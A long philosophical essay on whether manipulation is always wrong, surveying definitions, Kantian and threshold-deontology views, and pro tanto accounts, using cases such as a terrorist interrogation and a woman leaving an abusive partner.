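# Whether manipulation is always wrong or can be justified

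## What manipulation is and the ways it could be wrong

Manipulation is influencing what people think, feel or do without forcing them or simply giving them good reasons. Parents, lovers, salespeople and politicians all use it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is always wrong, wrong unless something more important is at stake, or not wrong in itself.

Robert Noggle opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) with an everyday case in which Tonya plans to do Y and Irving wants her to do X instead. Irving has given her his reasons without success, and he is unwilling to use force. Noggle lists ten other tactics Irving might use. He might charm Tonya so that she wants to please him by doing X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or nag her. He might make it clear that if she does Y he will sulk and withdraw his friendship, which people commonly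 call emotional blackmail. He might also exaggerate the advantages of X, play on a fear Tonya has about Y, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his.

One could reasonably call any of these manipulation, though some are debatable. If Y is seriously immoral, perhaps Irving does not manipulate Tonya by making her feel guilty about it, since she ought to feel guilty. All ten examples come from ordinary life. In a separate debate about free will, philosophers use the same word for something far more drastic, as when Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, describes neuroscientists who steer a man through a chip in his brain.

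### Three families of definition

It is hard to say what charm, guilt, nagging and emotional blackmail have in common. Many philosophers have thought that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as popular legend has it, because viewers would buy a drink without considering whether to. But on so strict a reading, hardly anything in ordinary life is manipulation. When Irving nags Tonya, for example, she still deliberates, though under strain. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation less strictly, as influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection and gaslighting, but it fits nagging poorly because nagging is hard to overlook.

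A broader definition, which counts every influence that does not work through reasons as manipulation, includes too much. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, points out that a customer who smiles at a clerk in the hope of better service offers no argument for it, yet few people would call that manipulation. Similarly, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give a smoker no new information, but it seems odd to say that they manipulate him.

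The second family of definitions treats manipulation as trickery. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. Irving's guilt trip also fits if he wants Tonya to feel more guilt than she has reason to.

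Trickery includes more than lying, and some lies may not be manipulation. Todd discusses a case from Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation in 1978. A man at a fork in the road sends people to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk, because he gets a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk. The travellers would feel duped, but probably not manipulated. Todd suspects this is because the man needs no special knowledge of them or of how their minds work. The larger problem for trickery accounts is that charm, nagging and emotional blackmail don't have to involve a trick. Irving, for example, may be telling Tonya the truth when he lets her know that he will sulk.

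A third family of definitions handles cases like that better by treating manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a physician who makes clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is the best course, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Allen Wood distinguishes pressure from coercion by the target's options. *Manipulation*, Harrison's (2015) review of the collection containing Wood's essay, explains that for Wood, coercion leaves a person with no acceptable alternative, while manipulation makes the alternatives less attractive without removing them. This accounts for the sulking friend but does little to explain Iago, and most of the writers in this family claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

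An obvious repair is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers the cases but does not explain why one word applies to both. Felicia Ackerman concluded in 1995 that no condition is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, and two books from 2025 still disagree, with Noggle offering a unifying definition and Cohen denying that there is one. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that if no feature is common to all cases of manipulation, no single moral reason can count against all of them. This is right, but it does not follow that some manipulation is innocent, because trickery might always be wrong for one reason and pressure always wrong for another.

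Roughly, manipulation is influencing what someone thinks, feels or does by tricking them, pressuring them or bypassing their reasoning, in a way that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion.

### Why a definition cannot settle the moral question

Noggle separates the question of which influences count as manipulation from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. *Manipulative Actions* gives an example that shows why this distinction helps. Students of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who studied conditioning, reportedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and eventually had him lecturing from the hallway. Most people will say at once that the students manipulated him, but it is much less clear whether they wronged him. If they did, it wasn't by lying, since they told him nothing.

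If manipulation is defined as wrongful influence other than coercion, it is always wrong, just as murder is always wrong if "murder" means wrongful homicide. Few philosophers define it this way, and Wood has given the main argument against doing so. He thinks that moral argument should identify facts about a situation that give us reasons to condemn or approve of it. A word can help with that only if people can apply it before they have reached a verdict. Suppose someone asks what was wrong with Irving's sulking and is told that it was manipulative. With an ordinary descriptive definition, this answer is informative because it refers to the pressure he put on Tonya. If "manipulative" already means "wrongful", the answer is only that his sulking was wrong because it was a wrongful kind of influence.

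Defining manipulation as wrong would not end any real disagreement. Wood describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have had security guards remove the heckler. Jongepier and Klenk remark that we might applaud the politician for it. Anyone who accepts the definition must say either that the applause would be a mistake or that the politician did not manipulate the heckler. Choosing between these requires working out whether he did anything wrong, which was the original question.

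Wood's argument counts only against definitions that include a final moral verdict on manipulation. A philosopher can still define manipulation by some feature, such as deception, that we have separate reasons to think bad. Jongepier and Klenk point out that the concept could be partly negative in meaning and still leave open whether manipulating someone is ever permissible. One can accept that manipulation is bad by definition and still hold that the good it does sometimes outweighs the bad.

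How broadly manipulation is defined matters much more. If it includes every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and is wrong whatever the consequences, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a radical conclusion that few would accept. Cohen's examples of manipulation on an ordinary morning show how radical it is. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed. You tell your small daughter that dressing faster than you will show she is truly a grown-up. You text a colleague a somewhat more dramatic reason for being late than the real one, because you know she is quick to feel disrespected. You manage a big smile for your grouchy landlord, whom you need to keep on your side.

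If the concept is that wide, a total prohibition on manipulation condemns what the parent and the tenant do. Even the milder view that manipulation always has something against it implies that the smile on the stairs needs a justification, however slight. It is easier to believe that the smile needs none, so a very broad definition pushes people toward the view that manipulation is morally neutral. Some social scientists already treat it that way. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss, for example, uses "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence".

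Defenders of stricter views can answer by narrowing the concept of manipulation, but they need a reason to exclude a case besides its being innocent. Todd considers a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping that his date will feel attracted to him without having reasoned about it. Many people would hesitate to say that he is trying to manipulate her. Todd assumes that a good account of manipulation should leave out influences that we rightly regard as unproblematic. If we followed that rule alone and excluded every innocent case, no counterexample could refute the claim that manipulation is always at least suspect, and the claim would have little value. Todd does have independent grounds for excluding the cologne, since wearing it exploits no special knowledge of the other person, and anyone who agrees to a date knows that such things happen on dates. We can check both facts without first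 deciding whether wearing the cologne is wrong.

### Four answers

Once the word no longer carries the verdict, there are four main answers to the moral question.

There are four views on whether manipulation is wrong. The first is that it is absolutely wrong, meaning wrong all things considered in every case, whatever the consequences, much as Kant held that lying is. The second is that it is pro tanto wrong, meaning there is always a moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh that one. The third is that it is presumptively wrong, meaning it is wrong unless some feature of the situation cancels the presumption, in which case no moral reason against it remains. The fourth is that manipulation as such is morally neutral, and whether it is wrong depends entirely on the case.

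Promises illustrate the difference between outweighing a reason and cancelling it. Suppose you break a promise to meet a friend in order to save several lives. You did the right thing, but your friend still had a claim on you, which was outweighed by the need to save those lives. Suppose instead that your friend rings beforehand and releases you from the promise. That cancels the claim, so you can stay at home without doing even a small wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, calls the first sort of justification an exception and the second an exemption, and uses "wrong by default" for any act that needs one or the other. The older phrase "prima facie wrong" is less reliable because its meaning varies between writers. Noggle uses it for a presumption that a situation can cancel, while Todd uses it for any act that is permissible only with an excuse or a justification.

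A different version of Tonya's story shows how the four answers apply. Tonya is now a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and plans to keep quiet until it explodes. Irving is an FBI interrogator who uses one of his tactics to get her to reveal the bomb's location.

| Answer | Was it wrong on balance? | Would an honest means have been morally better? | Does Irving owe Tonya anything for it? |
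|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutely wrong | Yes, even though it saved the city | Yes | Yes |
| Pro tanto wrong | No, the lives saved outweigh the wrong | Yes | Possibly an apology or an explanation |
| Presumptively wrong | No, her plot cancels the presumption | Not on this ground | No |
| Morally neutral | No, given the facts of the case | Not on this ground | No |

Few people can accept the first row, and the case is a standard objection to absolute views. The views in the last two rows agree on every verdict but start from different assumptions. An ordinary case shows the difference. Suppose Irving uses a guilt trip to get Tonya to the restaurant he prefers. If manipulation is presumptively wrong, he has wronged her, since nothing here cancels the presumption. If it is morally neutral, we would still have to ask whether he harmed her or violated some other right of hers.

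### Two tests

The third and fourth columns of the table correspond to two tests, which are useful mainly for distinguishing cases where something outweighs the wrong from cases where the situation removes it.

The first test is whether an honest means, had one been available, would still have been morally better. If Irving could have got the location from Tonya without manipulating her or doing anything comparably bad, then on the pro tanto view he should have. If her plot cancels the presumption, he had no moral reason to prefer the honest way. The comparison has to hold everything else equal, because an honest method might also be quicker or produce more reliable information, and those would be reasons to choose it whatever one thinks of manipulation.

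The test gives different results in different cases. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Noggle finds it plausible both that Irving does nothing wrong on balance and that an honest way of helping her would have been morally preferable. We would expect this result if the manipulation were a wrong that something else outweighed. By contrast, hardly anyone thinks a player who uses misdirection in a game should have looked for an honest way past an opponent. Results like these make a mixed position attractive, and Marcia Baron defends one on which the presumption against manipulation is sometimes cancelled and sometimes outweighed. The test relies on judgments about cases, and people who disagree about manipulation may disagree about those too, but using it requires them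 to say exactly what they disagree about.

The second test is to look for moral residue, which is what a justified but still pro tanto wrong act leaves behind, such as a duty to apologise, explain or compensate. If you break a promise to a friend to save lives, you still owe the friend at least an explanation. Sophie Gibert, who thinks manipulation is not wrong in itself, applies this test to a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology, and she takes this as a sign that there was nothing wrong with manipulating him.

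Parmer replies that the inference proves too much. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology when the police lock him up either, yet locking people up plainly needs a special justification. On Parmer's account, the man has forfeited his claim by what he did. The reply seems correct, and it limits what the test can show. A missing residue is evidence that nothing was merely outweighed, but it does not show whether the situation cancelled a presumption or there was none to begin with. A residue that is present also needs careful interpretation, because people apologise for plenty of things that were not wrong, such as being late when the train broke down.

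The two tests seem to agree in the case of the abusive partner. Once Tonya is safe, she could fairly expect Irving to tell her what he did and why, and he could not reasonably say it was none of her business.

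## Absolute bans and bans with a threshold

Philosophers rarely defend an absolute ban on manipulation, so the best case for one has to start from Kant's ban on lying.

### Kant on the murderer

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant criticized a German philosopher for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who is chasing our friend and asks whether the friend is hiding in our house. Constant thought that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Immanuel Kant accepted and defended the view Constant had criticized in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797).

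Kant assumes that the householder cannot avoid answering yes or no. *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025) explains that the householder cannot safely stay silent because the pursuer threatens to kill him too. Kant grants that a lie would not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer, but he thinks it would wrong people in general. Contracts depend on people being able to rely on what others declare, and a liar does what he can to make declarations worthless. Kant thinks that even the smallest exception to the ban on lying would make the duties based on contract uncertain.

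On Kant's view, the householder who tells the truth may harm his friend but does not wrong him, because he was never free to say anything else. If he lies, he is responsible for whatever follows, so he is to blame for the death if the friend has slipped out of the house and the murderer leaves because of the lie and meets him in the street.

This argument is weak. A lie told under threat of violence gives nobody a reason to distrust an ordinary contract such as a lease. Kant would say that the fault lies in the liar's principle, because it allows exceptions. But everyone could adopt the principle of lying only to people intent on murder without making contracts less reliable. Timmermann, who has written a book on the essay, calls the argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis.

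Even if the argument worked for lies, it would not apply to most manipulation, because someone who sulks or nags declares nothing false. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle doubts that we have an implied contract not to manipulate each other. People could not use language as they do without generally expecting each other to be truthful, but social life does not depend in the same way on expecting nobody to manipulate. Such a contract would also be nearly impossible to enforce, because to catch a manipulator we would have to know what he thought his target ought to feel and how he expected to change the target's feelings. Noggle makes an exception for friends and lovers, who he thinks have implicitly renounced manipulating each other. That counts against Irving's sulking if he and Tonya are friends, but the exception does not cover strangers.

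### A better Kantian argument

In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) finds a stronger argument in Kant's Formula of Humanity, the principle that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. On her reading, we treat someone as a mere means when we act toward her in a way she could not possibly agree to. If a borrower promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to, the lender cannot agree to this because she doesn't know it is happening. If she sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway, she is giving a gift rather than accepting a false promise. Korsgaard concludes that an act fails the test if it works only because the other person is ignorant or powerless.

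Iago clearly fails this test, as do most tricksters. Pressure is harder to rule out with it. Tonya knows that Irving is nagging her, and she can keep saying no. If she gives in to get some peace, that is just what Irving was trying to bring about, and she knew it all along.

Korsgaard also attributes a broader claim to Kant, that we treat people as mere means whenever we try to control what they do by anything except an appeal to reason. This claim condemns almost everybody, whereas the narrower argument permits a good deal of pressure. It forbids nagging, embellishing a story to get the reaction we want, which Korsgaard describes as an everyday temptation, and presumably the smile for the grouchy landlord. Korsgaard also raises a difficulty that she thinks troubled Plato. Any argument has to be presented somehow, and it may be impossible to put a case to someone who admires you without taking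 advantage of the admiration.

Korsgaard does not think that a Kantian must tell the murderer the truth. Another of Kant's principles, the Formula of Universal Law, allows us to act only on principles that everyone could act on at once. Lies normally fail this test, since nobody would believe a kind of statement that was always false. But Korsgaard argues that a lie can pass if the murderer hides his purpose. He assumes the householder does not know he is a murderer, so he would believe her even if everyone always lied to murderers.

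She therefore proposes a theory with two levels, a structure she borrows from John Rawls. The Formula of Humanity is the ideal for ordinary life. You may depart from it when dealing with evil, if living up to it would make you a tool of the evildoer, but you may never depart from the Formula of Universal Law. On this view, a good person would lie to the murderer and regret having to.

This exception depends, oddly, on the murderer hiding his purpose. If he announces it, the first argument no longer applies, and Korsgaard advises refusing to answer and lying only if he extorts an answer by force. Timmermann points out that the murderer in the traditional story carries a drawn sword and hides nothing, and he asks why we should be freer to lie to a devious murderer than to an honest one. The argument also permits too much. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find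 deserving people to give money to. Because he too is deceiving you, the Formula of Universal Law does not forbid lying to him to get the money. She accepts this, but adds that you have no good reason to lie and would do better to let him know that you see what he is doing.

Her second level is still the more promising part for a theory of manipulation. It allows exceptions that don't depend on counting lives, and it explains why even a justified manipulator might wish he had not needed to manipulate anyone.

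### Noggle's position in 1996

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) treats manipulation as pro tanto wrong, in the terms used here, although readers sometimes take it as a modern defence of the absolute view. Noggle sets out to show that every form of manipulative action is blameworthy, and he argues that manipulating a person degrades her by treating her as less than a person. But he says in a note that although degrading someone always counts against an act, it may not do so decisively. He adds that it might be permissible to lead someone astray for a while if that is the only way to get her into a much better state of mind, depending on how important the better state is and how bad the temporary one is. He says he has no general theory of when the good results outweigh the wrong.

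### The captured terrorist

An absolutist must say that Irving, the FBI interrogator, may not manipulate Tonya into revealing where her bomb is, even if the city is destroyed as a result. One defence is to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. On this view, if Irving stays honest and the bomb explodes, Tonya has killed the victims, while Irving has only allowed their deaths. Korsgaard describes a similar idea in Kant, that once you have appealed straightforwardly to someone's reason, responsibility passes from you to them.

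The distinction matters, but it cannot support an absolute ban by itself. It might show that preventing a harm is less urgent than not causing an equal one, but Irving would be playing on one woman's vanity to prevent mass death, and those harms are far from equal. Philippa Foot relied on a distinction of this kind, yet Moore (1989), in *Torture and the Balance of Evils*, reads her as holding that good consequences can sometimes justify breaking the duty not to harm. Irving is also not a bystander, because protecting the city is his job.

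The absolutist must also explain why force is sometimes permissible if manipulation never is. Nearly everyone agrees that the police may arrest Tonya and lock her up, so it is strange to say that they may not flatter her. Kant did think lying worse than coercion, because it interferes more directly with a person's reason, and Korsgaard mentions Cardinal Newman's suggestion that the right response to the murderer is to knock him down and call the police. But most people in Tonya's position would rather be flattered than knocked down.

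The other defence is to deny that Irving manipulates Tonya. According to *Manipulative Actions*, someone who describes starving children vividly to make you as sad as he thinks you should be has not manipulated you, because he is moving your emotions toward what he takes to be the right state. The same applies when Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about planning a massacre.

This seems right about guilt. But suppose that guilt doesn't work on Tonya, and Irving instead invents a story that her comrades are laughing at her and saying the bomb was never properly wired, hoping that wounded pride will make her prove them wrong. Any reasonable definition of manipulation includes this, and it still seems that he should do it. An absolutist could add that Tonya has lost her right not to be manipulated, but then the ban has an exception for wrongdoers and is no longer absolute.

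### How a threshold works

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results overall. Threshold deontology keeps the ban on such acts in ordinary cases but lifts it when the stakes are high enough. Christa Johnson contrasts two cases. Leona could kill one healthy person to save five dying patients, and Janik could kill one innocent bystander to save millions. Many people think Leona must not do it but Janik may. An absolutist has to forbid both killings, while someone who counts only lives saved has to permit both.

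In *Deontology at the Threshold*, Alexander (2000) describes the threshold view before arguing against it. On this view, you may not torture one innocent person to save two or three others from torture, even though that would be the better result. The act stays wrong as the number of people you could save rises, until that number reaches the threshold. Then the consequences override the prohibition, and torture becomes permissible or perhaps obligatory.

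Alexander is describing Michael Moore's view. Moore was writing about an Israeli commission that had largely defended the interrogation methods of the General Security Service, the country's internal security agency. He thought that torturing an innocent person could be justified, but only to avert something so terrible that an interrogator would almost never, if ever, face such a case. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, reports an analogy that Moore took from Joseph Raz. Bad consequences can pile up without making any difference to what one may do until they are bad enough, just as water can rise behind a dam for a long time before it spills over the top.

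Moore's threshold is for torture, and it would be odd to use the same one for flattery. Alexander and Moore disagree about thresholds. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Deontological Ethics* (2007), they distinguish a simple version of the view, with one threshold for every prohibition, from a sliding scale on which graver wrongs have higher thresholds. Most people who believe in thresholds probably want the sliding scale. Cook suggests that one might lie, but not commit murder, to save a few innocent people.

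How grave a wrong is has to depend on the act itself. If we called torture graver than manipulation only because more lives must be at stake to justify it, we would be arguing in a circle. Torture is graver because it causes agony and often lasting injury, and because it aims to leave the victim unable to hold out. Tonya may feel foolish when she learns that Irving invented the story about her comrades, but she is not hurt, and she could have kept quiet. Manipulation cannot have a single threshold, because some forms are much graver than others. Convincing someone over several months that she is losing her mind does the kind of damage that makes torture so bad, so its threshold should be much closer to torture's than to flattery's.

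### An example with numbers

For illustration, suppose that Tonya's bomb will kill 200 people unless she reveals where it is. Suppose also that the threshold is five expected lives saved for Irving's invented story and 100 for torturing her. The expected number of lives saved is 200 multiplied by the probability that the method works.

| Probability that the method works | Expected lives saved | Invented story (threshold 5) | Torture (threshold 100) |
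|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | Permissible | Permissible |
| 30% | 60 | Permissible | Wrong |
| 3% | 6 | Permissible | Wrong |
| 2% | 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

Dividing each threshold by 200 gives the lowest probability at which the method is permissible, which is 2.5% for the story and 50% for torture.

The relevant probability is how much manipulation raises the chance of success compared with an honest appeal. Suppose there is time for only one attempt, the story has a 30% chance of working, and an honest appeal has a 25% chance. The story adds five percentage points, or ten expected lives, so Irving may use it. If the honest appeal has a 28% chance, the story adds only four expected lives, so he has to be honest.

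Not every defender of thresholds would multiply like this. Cook quotes Thomas Nagel as saying we should respect absolute restrictions unless the reasons for breaking them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". On that view, a 3% chance would never be enough, however large the bomb. This seems too strict for mild manipulation. If a harmless fib had a 3% chance of saving 200 people, and nothing else had any chance, it would be hard to explain to their families why Irving did not try it.

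Multiplying is also difficult when the stakes are enormous. Pruss (2022) argues against threshold deontology from the case of inquisitors who tortured heretics. They believed heretics were heading for eternal misery and that torture had a significant chance of saving them. If they had been right, the benefit would have passed any threshold, yet Pruss thinks the torture would still have been open to moral criticism. A defender can accept some criticism, because an act that passes the threshold may still leave a moral residue. But anyone who thinks the inquisitors would have acted wrongly even if their beliefs were true needs either a limit on how much such stakes can justify or an absolute ban on torture. It is much less clear that we need an absolute ban on milder methods, since few people would be shocked by a missionary who knew the same facts and used a little flattery.

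### Is any threshold arbitrary?

Alexander's main objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Why should it take five expected lives to justify Irving's story, and not four or six? A threshold also seems to give Irving a reason to help more people into the building with the bomb. Suppose the story is certain to work and four people are inside. Irving isn't allowed to tell it, but if a fifth person walks in, he is, and all five will live.

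One reply is that the threshold is vague. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but some piles clearly are heaps and three grains clearly are not. Likewise, it can be clear that Irving may manipulate Tonya to save a city but not to save himself some paperwork, even if no exact number separates the two cases. Vagueness also answers the objection about the person at the door, since nobody could claim that she in particular made the difference. Cook proposes locating thresholds by appeal to common moral intuitions. That would make the number less arbitrary in one sense, because it wouldn't depend on a single philosopher's taste, but we could learn from a survey where people draw the line and still not know why it belongs there.

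Neither reply addresses the deeper part of the objection, that deontologists have no reason to believe in thresholds except that they need them to avoid terrible conclusions. Korsgaard has a related worry about the common-sense rule that we may break a moral rule when keeping it would be "very bad". She asks why slightly bad consequences don't also justify breaking it if very bad ones do.

*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) argues that the most stringent obligation wins both below and above the threshold. The duty not to torture is more stringent than the duty to save two or three people, but less stringent than the duty to save a great many. The threshold is the point where the balance changes, so it doesn't have to be added to the theory separately. This is the best of the replies, but it makes threshold deontology look very much like the view that manipulation is pro tanto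 wrong. If the duty to save people is weighed against the prohibition no matter how many people are at stake, the image of the dam is misleading, and a pair of scales would be more accurate.

### When the threshold is very low

Some deontologists would resist this. Cook argues that a view counts as deontological only if its thresholds are high, since a prohibition that gives way to trivial benefits is hardly a prohibition. He is answering Saul Smilansky, who thinks anyone who lets consequences override prohibitions is really a pluralist, someone who weighs several kinds of moral reason. In *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology*, Spector (2021) also treats "balance deontology" and threshold deontology as separate structures, though he counts both as matters of degree.

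A high threshold is implausible for mild manipulation. Suppose a friend has had too much to drink and is about to drive home, and you stop him by pretending to be hurt that he is leaving so early. If the chance of a fatal accident was one in ten thousand, you have saved a ten-thousandth of an expected life. The threshold of five lives that seemed modest for Irving is 50,000 times higher than that. Anyone who thinks you acted rightly has to set the threshold for such a small pretence at a tiny fraction of a life. At that level it hardly matters whether we call it a threshold or a weight, because on both views you should go ahead if the benefit exceeds a certain small amount.

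The threshold view and the view that manipulation is pro tanto wrong can still have different implications once the benefit is large enough. Suppose Irving can tell Tonya a mild story with an 80% chance of working or a cruel one, about the death of her child, with an 81% chance. If passing the threshold switches the prohibition off, only the results matter, and he should tell the cruel story because it saves two more lives in expectation. If the wrong of manipulating her still counts, those two lives have to justify the extra cruelty. Defenders of the threshold view can also require this justification, but only if they accept that the prohibition keeps its force after the stakes override it, which people who think manipulation is pro tanto wrong already believe.

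## When other moral reasons outweigh manipulation

If other moral reasons can outweigh the reason against manipulation, we need to know what gives that reason its weight and which reasons can outweigh it. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the standard account of such weights in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping people and not harming them, and that these duties have no fixed ranking. Each duty depends on one feature of an act, such as the fact that it breaks a promise, but whether the act is right depends on all its features together.

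Breaking a promise to a friend to save lives is close to Ross's own example. He thought you should feel compunction about it, though not shame, and should make it up to your friend somehow. He called duties like keeping a promise "prima facie", though he disliked the phrase because it suggests they might be mere appearances. Philosophers now usually call them pro tanto.

Ross did not list a duty not to manipulate. He derived the duty not to lie from an implicit promise to tell the truth, which he thought we make by entering a conversation. If Noggle is right to doubt that strangers have an implied contract not to manipulate each other, the moral weight of a duty not to manipulate must come from something other than an implicit promise.

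### Renzo's argument

Massimo Renzo proposes a source for the wrongness of manipulation in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025). By his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, aiming to make her either fail to do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

Renzo stresses that a manipulator needs his target to think. Hitting someone on the head could also stop her from acting on her reasons, but it would not be manipulation, as Renzo points out in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021). Tom Sawyer's friends decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting a fence. Tom's feigned enthusiasm works because they can consider what would be fun, and he has arranged for them to get it wrong.

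Renzo thinks manipulation is a special way of using someone as a means. Kantians think that people deserve respect because they can recognise reasons and act on them. A manipulator's plan uses that ability and needs it to work incorrectly. Renzo describes the target's agency as "turned against itself" for the manipulator's ends.

An example from the 2021 paper shows why it matters that someone does this on purpose. Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and she concludes that she has a duty to kill him. She would have reasoned the same way if an optical illusion had misled her, or if Al had made an honest mistake. Renzo grants that she is equally responsible for her choice in all three versions. Nobody wrongs her in the optical illusion version, so bad evidence alone can't be what wrongs her. If she has a complaint specific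 to the first version, it must be about how Al used her.

This argument applies even when the manipulator is not selfish. Suppose Irving tricks Tonya into achieving something she wants. Renzo argues that Irving still imposes an end of his own on her, namely her success, because he does not treat her as free to decide whether or how to pursue her goal. If Renzo is right, kindness can help to outweigh the wrong but cannot remove it.

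The argument works better for trickery than for pressure. When Irving truthfully warns Tonya that he will sulk, he gives her a real, if petty, reason to give in, and she may respond to that reason well. Renzo could say that this is not manipulation, or that Irving is getting her to give his moods more weight than they deserve. Either way, the argument shows that something is wrong with every case in which the manipulator intends the target to reason badly, which may not include everything people call manipulation.

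Renzo's argument also leaves open how serious the wrong is. If you trick a friend into turning up at her own surprise party, you have made her reasoning serve your plan. The argument seems to imply that you have wronged her a little, and anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to think that the situation cancels the wrong rather than outweighing it. But the implication is easier to accept once we notice that her enjoyment of the party more than outweighs such a small wrong.

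### What can go on the other side

Other moral reasons can outweigh the wrong of manipulating a person only if three conditions are met. The manipulation must be necessary, meaning that no less wrongful method has a similar chance of working. It must be proportionate, meaning that the good at stake is large compared with the wrong and any damage the manipulation does. And it must be likely enough to succeed, because a good that is unlikely to come about weighs less.

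The first condition includes the absence of any honest means, but that absence alone does not justify manipulation. If Irving cannot honestly persuade Tonya to go to his favourite restaurant, he should eat somewhere else. People also tend to underestimate how many honest means they have. Those who say they tried everything have often just repeated the same argument. But necessity does not always require trying the honest method first, since a failed attempt may put the target on guard or use up the available time.

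**Preventing serious harm to other people** is the easiest justification to accept. Suppose Tonya's father can no longer see well but insists on driving his grandchildren home, and arguments about his eyesight only offend him. Tonya tells him, with some exaggeration, that the children love hearing his stories in the back seat, and he hands her the keys. She could honestly refuse to let the children into the car, but he would still drive himself home and might hit someone. The danger is serious, and flattery is likely to work and does him very little harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that a target's evil intention could also count in favour of manipulation, as with the captured terrorist. Tonya's father has no such intention, but he is the source of the danger, and that seems to matter too.

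Manipulation is harder to justify when the target is not causing the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose you get a colleague to give a week's pay to famine relief by making her feel far guiltier about her holiday than she should. The money may well save a life. But there will be another famine appeal next month, and if the lives at stake were always enough to justify manipulation, nobody could ever object to being manipulated for a good cause. Someone who is not causing a harm has a stronger claim to decide for herself how much to do about it. Only an emergency in which few other people could help would outweigh that claim.

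**The target's own benefit** is a less reliable justification, because the manipulator has to know what is good for the target. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation replaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with the choices of outsiders, who probably lack critical information. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein says the central objection to manipulation comes from a version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, according to which people know what is in their best interests.

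The encyclopedia has an example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers for her and makes her better at examining her own life. The teacher knows more than the student about the class, but probably much less about what she would give up to take it, such as time with a sick parent or a subject she loves. When an outsider does know better, as sometimes happens, especially with a plain fact or a danger the target has never faced, he can usually just tell her. Benefit justifies manipulation mainly when the target has the information but temporarily cannot use it.

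Manipulation is easier to justify when it serves the target's own settled goals, because the manipulator then relies on her idea of what is good for her instead of his own. He still has to show that the goal is settled and that she is having a lapse, not changing her mind. This can be hard to tell from outside. The evidence is stronger if she chose the goal calmly, if she predicted that she would be tempted, and if nothing has happened since that she had not already considered. The justification fails if she has learned something new or if she adopted the goal under pressure from the manipulator.

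### Tonya and the abusive partner

Suppose Tonya has left a partner who beat her twice, and has been staying with Irving's sister for three weeks. Her partner now rings every night to say he has changed, and this evening she starts packing to go back to him. Irving reminds her why she left, and she says she knows all that. So he tells her that his sister has done a lot for her and would be heartbroken if she went. In fact his sister would be worried but not heartbroken. Tonya feels guilty, unpacks and stays.

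Irving seems to have acted permissibly. The danger is grave, the goal is Tonya's own, the guilt trip is mild, and he tried reasoning with her first. Any account of why manipulation is wrong still has to explain why an honest way of keeping her there would have been better. This is somewhat hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, since Irving is protecting a decision Tonya made autonomously. The encyclopedia suggests a possible answer, that Irving briefly undermines her autonomy but increases it overall. Renzo offers a simpler explanation, that Irving got her to stay for a bad reason when she had good ones.

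The verdict changes if the stakes are lower. If Tonya's partner is merely selfish and dull, going back to him may be a mistake, but it is one she is entitled to make. Irving may then argue with her as much as she will put up with, but he should not invent his sister's heartbreak. If the partner belittles her and controls her money but has never been violent, the case is harder. A mild guilt trip that gains her a few days to think seems defensible, but a long campaign of guilt trips does not.

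The alternatives matter just as much. Perhaps Tonya wrote herself a letter on the day she left, describing what he did to her. Reading it may upset her badly, but asking her to read it is not manipulation if the letter is accurate and she has reason to be upset. Irving could also ask her to wait until morning, or to call a domestic violence helpline before deciding. If one of these would probably have worked and Irving used guilt because it was quicker, the manipulation was not necessary.

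Some tactics would be wrong even if they worked. Irving might tell Tonya that she has always been a terrible judge of people and had better let him decide. This could keep her in the house, but she needs confidence in her own judgment to stay away from her abusive partner for good, and the partner may have spent years wearing it down. Falsely telling her that the partner has a new girlfriend does less damage to her judgment, but she can easily find out that it is false.

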